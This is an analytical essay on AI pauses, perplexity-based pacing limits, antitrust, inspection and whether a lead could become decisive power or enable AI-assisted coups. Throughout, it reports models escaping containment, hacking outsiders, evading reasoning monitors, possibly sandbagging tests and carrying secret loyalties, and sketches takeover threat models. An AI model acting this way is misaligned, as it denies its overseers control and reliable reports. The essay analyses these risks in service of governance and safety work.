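Bostrom's model assumes that someone can choose the date, but in practice no one controls it. He also lists many ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. It could move the work to secret programmes or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military. A short pause could become a permanent ban, or leave behind an enforcement system that a government uses to control its citizens.

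He also worries that progress in chips and algorithms would continue during the pause. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, those two factors alone would multiply effective compute about twentyfold in two years. Developers who resumed training with the same budget could then make a much larger jump than ever before, without experience of the systems in between. A pause that covered algorithm research would reduce this problem, but would be much harder to enforce.

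Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one where the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, which he estimates is now a few months. If two countries are level, he suggests both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

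### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has tried several small pauses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped its staff from using a model trained for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, much as Bostrom assumes in his model.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that much of the paused work was waiting for more secure computing environments, and that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work there first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule for later emergencies. Under this rule, automated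 monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies kept developing new models.

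The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

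So a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice, even though this loses it money and time. But both training pauses followed security failures, and OpenAI resumed once it had improved its containment. Eleven days is also much shorter than the months or years in Bostrom's scenarios. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what he has in mind because test results led to the delay, though OpenAI kept developing other models in the meantime.

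Companies also may not always act on warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

### Proposals for a common speed limit

In 2024, Dario Amodei called for "robust military superiority" through AI. Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and added that progress "will still seem fast". Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The industry now prefers the word "pacing" to "pausing", which matters because a company can claim to be pacing itself without ever stopping.

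Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

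Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Its own tests suggest that limit may be near, since GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the model's system card.

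### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to measure how close a model is to a limit. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that came next in a text. The product is 1/16, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model were choosing each word from four equally likely options. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

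Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, that loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity has a real advantage over the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty. If a company finds a more efficient algorithm, its models can improve without any extra computing power, and the improvement still appears in the loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that the loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses everything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives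 some of the figures behind this objection, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss also missed gains in capability over a longer period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. The loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

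Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game, because companies can change the number by reorganising their training or the format of the test. For example, a company near its limit could leave some source code out of pretraining and teach the model programming afterwards. Its loss on code would look worse, but the finished model might program just as well. Companies' figures also aren't comparable, since each company measures loss on its own code.

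His remaining objection is that a limit on the loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. METR suspects that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions, which gives this objection some support. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

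Those measures are closer to what people fear, but harder to obtain. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, but it has much less opportunity to fake its loss during pretraining. Perplexity could therefore be a useful early warning, with a sudden improvement triggering closer tests, though it would be a poor limit by itself.

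### Rivals and antitrust law

If a company pauses alone, a less careful one may overtake it. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules would stop cautious laboratories from falling behind.

But competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

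Critics see the request for a waiver as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could distinguish sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, which is fairly easy to defend, from agreeing on how fast to improve a product.

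In Pachocki's original version of the perplexity proposal, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually. This may look less like a cartel, but matching promises might still be legally risky, since the lawsuit targets leaders for their public statements. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with each other.

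### Checking that everyone has stopped

Inspectors would find some kinds of pause much easier to check than others. They can tell from a data centre's power use whether it is running, so an agreement to leave whole sites idle would be fairly hard to cheat on at known locations. But companies earn their money by serving customers and would want to keep doing so during a pause, and the chips they use for this can also train models. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from ordinary service, since the model is producing answers much of the time in both cases. A limit that pushed companies towards reinforcement learning would therefore make their training harder for outsiders to detect.

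Inspectors therefore also need access to a company's records. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic proposes that laboratories report how they divide their computing power among uses. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access similar to that of its internal risk teams and would report incidents.

Existing arrangements fall well short of this. After Anthropic redacted its October assessment, METR could still say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. That is better than nothing, but a rival deciding whether to stop its own training would want to see the evidence.

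Evaluators also need a way to have their findings enforced. Amodei compares independent monitoring to the oversight of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words, but that delay was voluntary and the company could reverse it.

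### Legislation after the midterms

The main American agreement is still voluntary. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", and in November he outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

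A law became more likely that month, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. He wants to preserve America's lead and opposed global AI regulation at Shenzhen. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

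Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's approval. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. A committee could use these to obtain evidence that companies have kept from the public, such as how they divide their computing power or how often their monitors raise alarms. This would not slow the companies down, but legislators need such information to write an effective limit.

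Lawmakers may not have long. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. For rules to be in force before then, Congress would have to pass a bill and regulators would have to hire staff and write the rules, all within about fourteen months. A law passed sooner could let regulators order a pause and leave the exact threshold until later, though companies would probably challenge such a broad power in court.

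### Evidence that a pause can hold

A company could begin by publishing a limit and stopping when it reached that limit, before any accident. It would need to stay stopped until it met a safety standard it had also published, even if a rival released a better model in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not test whether a company would do this, because OpenAI had announced no limit or standard beforehand.

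At least two rivals would then need to stop together. The United States and China could try a one-month halt to large training runs at a few named data centres, with inspectors from both sides. To test the inspectors, each government could secretly order small forbidden runs at its own sites. If the inspectors missed most of these runs, neither government should rely on the same methods for a longer halt.

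Finally, someone would have to show that the pause was useful. Outside teams could plant faults and measure what share of them developers find before and after the pause. If the share rose sharply, that would be a good case for pausing again. If it hardly changed, a longer pause would need a better research plan. Even a successful month would be weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, since a side that cheats gains more as the other falls further behind.

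## Whether a temporary lead could become lasting power

A country or company that kept developing AI while its rivals paused would gain a lead of a few months. Those months could make very little difference, or they could give it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, the leading project will finish before a project three months behind reaches human level. If the transition takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time and copy one another's methods. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible, but Bostrom thinks the leader would probably still win, because progress would speed up once the AI did most of the work of improving itself.

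### How a fixed lead grows

Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable as its rival (2^0.5). Now suppose instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, as could happen when AI speeds up its own research.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage, doubling every year | Leader's advantage, each doubling 20% shorter |
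|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 36 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 48 | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 54 | 1.4 times | 8.6 times |
| 57 | 1.4 times | 30 times |

For two years, an observer would struggle to tell these races apart. The accelerating race reaches infinity in month 60, so its last rows in the table are only illustrative. Once real growth slowed, the follower would close the gap.

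In this example, once AI automates AI research, the gap between leader and follower grows only while progress keeps accelerating and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect one winner often believe any such gap can only grow. Even while it grows, the follower reaches every level six months after the leader did. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop the follower.

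In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo used historical cases to argue that a slow takeoff could also produce a single winner. He planned an improved version but never wrote it, because he realised he had made "a big mistake" in the original argument.

### From capability to power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or take control of the resources of space. Most of these would require factories, and six months is a short time to build many. Sabotaging or outwitting the follower would take much less hardware, so a leader short of time would probably try that first.

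In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), Paul Christiano argued that a team with a $1 billion budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a team could gain a decisive advantage only through a rapid change that surprised everyone else. For example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

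AI companies now start from a much stronger position. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would have to grow about 150-fold to reach the $10 trillion that Christiano called modest. But he also thought a government confiscating such a company's assets was more likely than the company robbing the world without serious repercussions.

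The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that lead to take over the world. Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One suggested that a government facing equal chances of dominance and destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on how much its holder will risk.

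### What wears a lead away

Theft could suddenly erase much of a lead. A very expensive training run produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The thief would still need chips to run many copies and would not necessarily know how to build the next version. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the United States has to discount its lead over China for the chance of theft. If that chance is one in three, a nine-month lead is worth about six months on average.

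Followers can also learn without stealing, by hiring a rival's staff or, if nothing stops them, by training their own model on a public model's answers. Sometimes they can learn enough from a rumour, as happened with OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best public models. They are further behind the laboratories' internal systems. If, for example, open models trail public ones by six months and public ones trail internal ones by three, open models trail internal ones by nine months. A leader could make copying harder by releasing nothing, but it would lose the customers who help pay for its chips.

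No AI company makes everything it needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and says it will need more. Chip makers and cloud companies that feared domination could refuse to supply a leader, though this would not stop a leader that could win with the chips it already had. To preserve this check, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to keep data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, and to make sure many parties have access to the best models.

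### Why people might seize power before AI could

An AI that wanted to take over would start with almost no power and would have to acquire money, allies and machines without anyone stopping it. A president already commands an army, and the head of an AI company already has data centres, wealth and access to officials. Either would need AI mainly for work that other people might refuse to do. A takeover by people may therefore require less capable systems than a takeover by AI.

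AI that can do the work of a superpower's armed forces can probably do most AI research too, so it might produce a superintelligence within months.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, which is that it normally takes the cooperation of many people. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, but a leader who replaced them with AI systems that obey only the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

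A coup could also start with someone at an AI company training a model to serve one person secretly while appearing to follow the law. Governments and armed forces might then adopt the model widely, and it could pass its secret loyalty on to the systems it helped build. A small group might instead gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. For example, a few people inside a leading company could have the equivalent of a million skilled workers without anyone outside knowing.

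Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They say companies should keep records of how insiders use their strongest systems, let outside auditors check the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with more than one group. They also say governments should require military AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and avoid relying on a single supplier.

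These safeguards have to be in place before anyone needs them, and some depend on methods that don't work well yet. If auditors can't rule out hidden misalignment, they can't rule out a hidden loyalty either, since both are goals that a model conceals. Sharing capabilities widely also gives thieves and other criminals more chances to get them.

One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* objects that a coup by people would make a takeover by AI much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control the AI while it did so. If so, preventing human coups also reduces the risk from misaligned AI, and the two efforts compete for attention less than they seem to.

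### One project or several

Western governments could merge their AI companies into a single project to reduce racing between them. Merging three equal companies would triple the computing power available to one project. If hardware and spending together increase computing power 3.75-fold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' figures, the merger would bring a one-time gain equal to about ten months of growth.

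A larger lead could give the United States time to slow down when the risks were greatest. But Forethought warns that China might merge its own companies in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

A single project would probably be easier to protect, since it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more help from the government. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to secure than the separate companies had.

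The main argument for having several AI projects instead of one is that power would be less concentrated. Competitors have experts who can recognise each other's misconduct, and they have a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to keep customers, which gives the public access to advanced AI. A single project would face neither pressure and would work more closely with the president. Governments could let other firms adapt and sell its models, or ban it from political lobbying, but the people in charge could reverse those policies more easily than they could create new competitors.

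Forethought's best guess was that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it risks concentrating power, though it considered the question very unclear. Another Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively prefers a project run by several countries. Such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly, which could leave more time for safety but would concentrate power. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralisation, accepts that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

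The choice between a monopoly and several regulated projects depends on how much safety work the extra time would allow. If ten months would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, a monopoly might be worth its dangers. But if China sped up and erased most of that time, governments would have concentrated power for very little safety benefit. Several regulated projects look like the better starting point, since governments can merge companies later but would find it much harder to break up a project that already controlled superintelligence.

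### Who would decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1* (2026), shows how few people could decide what a leading company does with its lead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

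Public shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of that vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their votes matter mainly if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share is then divided in the same proportions as the public vote. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

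In October the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Counting the founders, eleven people were behind the two special shares.

Employees also have a special class of share, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

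This structure makes it very hard for an investor to buy control of Anthropic, and lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. It offers less protection against insiders, because the trustees can act only on what they know and replacing a director takes time. A small group that secretly controlled the company's best model also might not need to win a vote.

### Open global investment

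Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes giving far more people a stake in AGI. One or more companies would develop it under government safety rules, and investors anywhere could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Some of their data centres could be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke that promise. A rival that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

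Bostrom compares open investment with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of about 0.96. Open investment is therefore somewhat less unequal by this measure, but people too poor to buy shares would still have little direct influence.

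Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but Anthropic's public offering spreads only the profits. A foreign wealth fund can buy Anthropic's stock, but its votes usually won't affect the company's decisions.

Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and does not hold it strongly. He accepts that, today, shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. In his one-company example, governments help the company gain a big lead by hindering its competitors, which it can then buy. That would create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors want to prevent.

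### Signs that a lead is widening

A follower can reduce how many months it trails the leader and still fall further behind in capability if AI progress speeds up enough. For example, if the follower cuts its delay from six months to three while the time AI takes to double in capability falls from twelve months to four, the leader's advantage rises from 1.4 times to 1.7 times. Evaluators therefore need to track both the delay and the pace of progress.

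Evaluators could record when each company's internal models first reach a fixed level of capability, and when its rivals and the best open model reach it. The lead would be compounding if the delay, measured in doublings, grew over several generations, but not if companies kept overtaking one another. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that leading companies could still lose ground within months. Evaluators would need access to internal models, because public results would not show the progress of a leader that had stopped releasing its best ones.

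The danger of a coup needs separate evidence, because it could grow even if no company pulled ahead of the others. Tests of whether auditors can find planted faults could include hidden loyalties among those faults. Companies could report how many people can use their strongest system without anyone else's approval. Evaluators could check whether models refuse clearly illegal orders from their own developer's leaders, including many hours into a task. A refusal in a short conversation would not be enough, as Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer shows.
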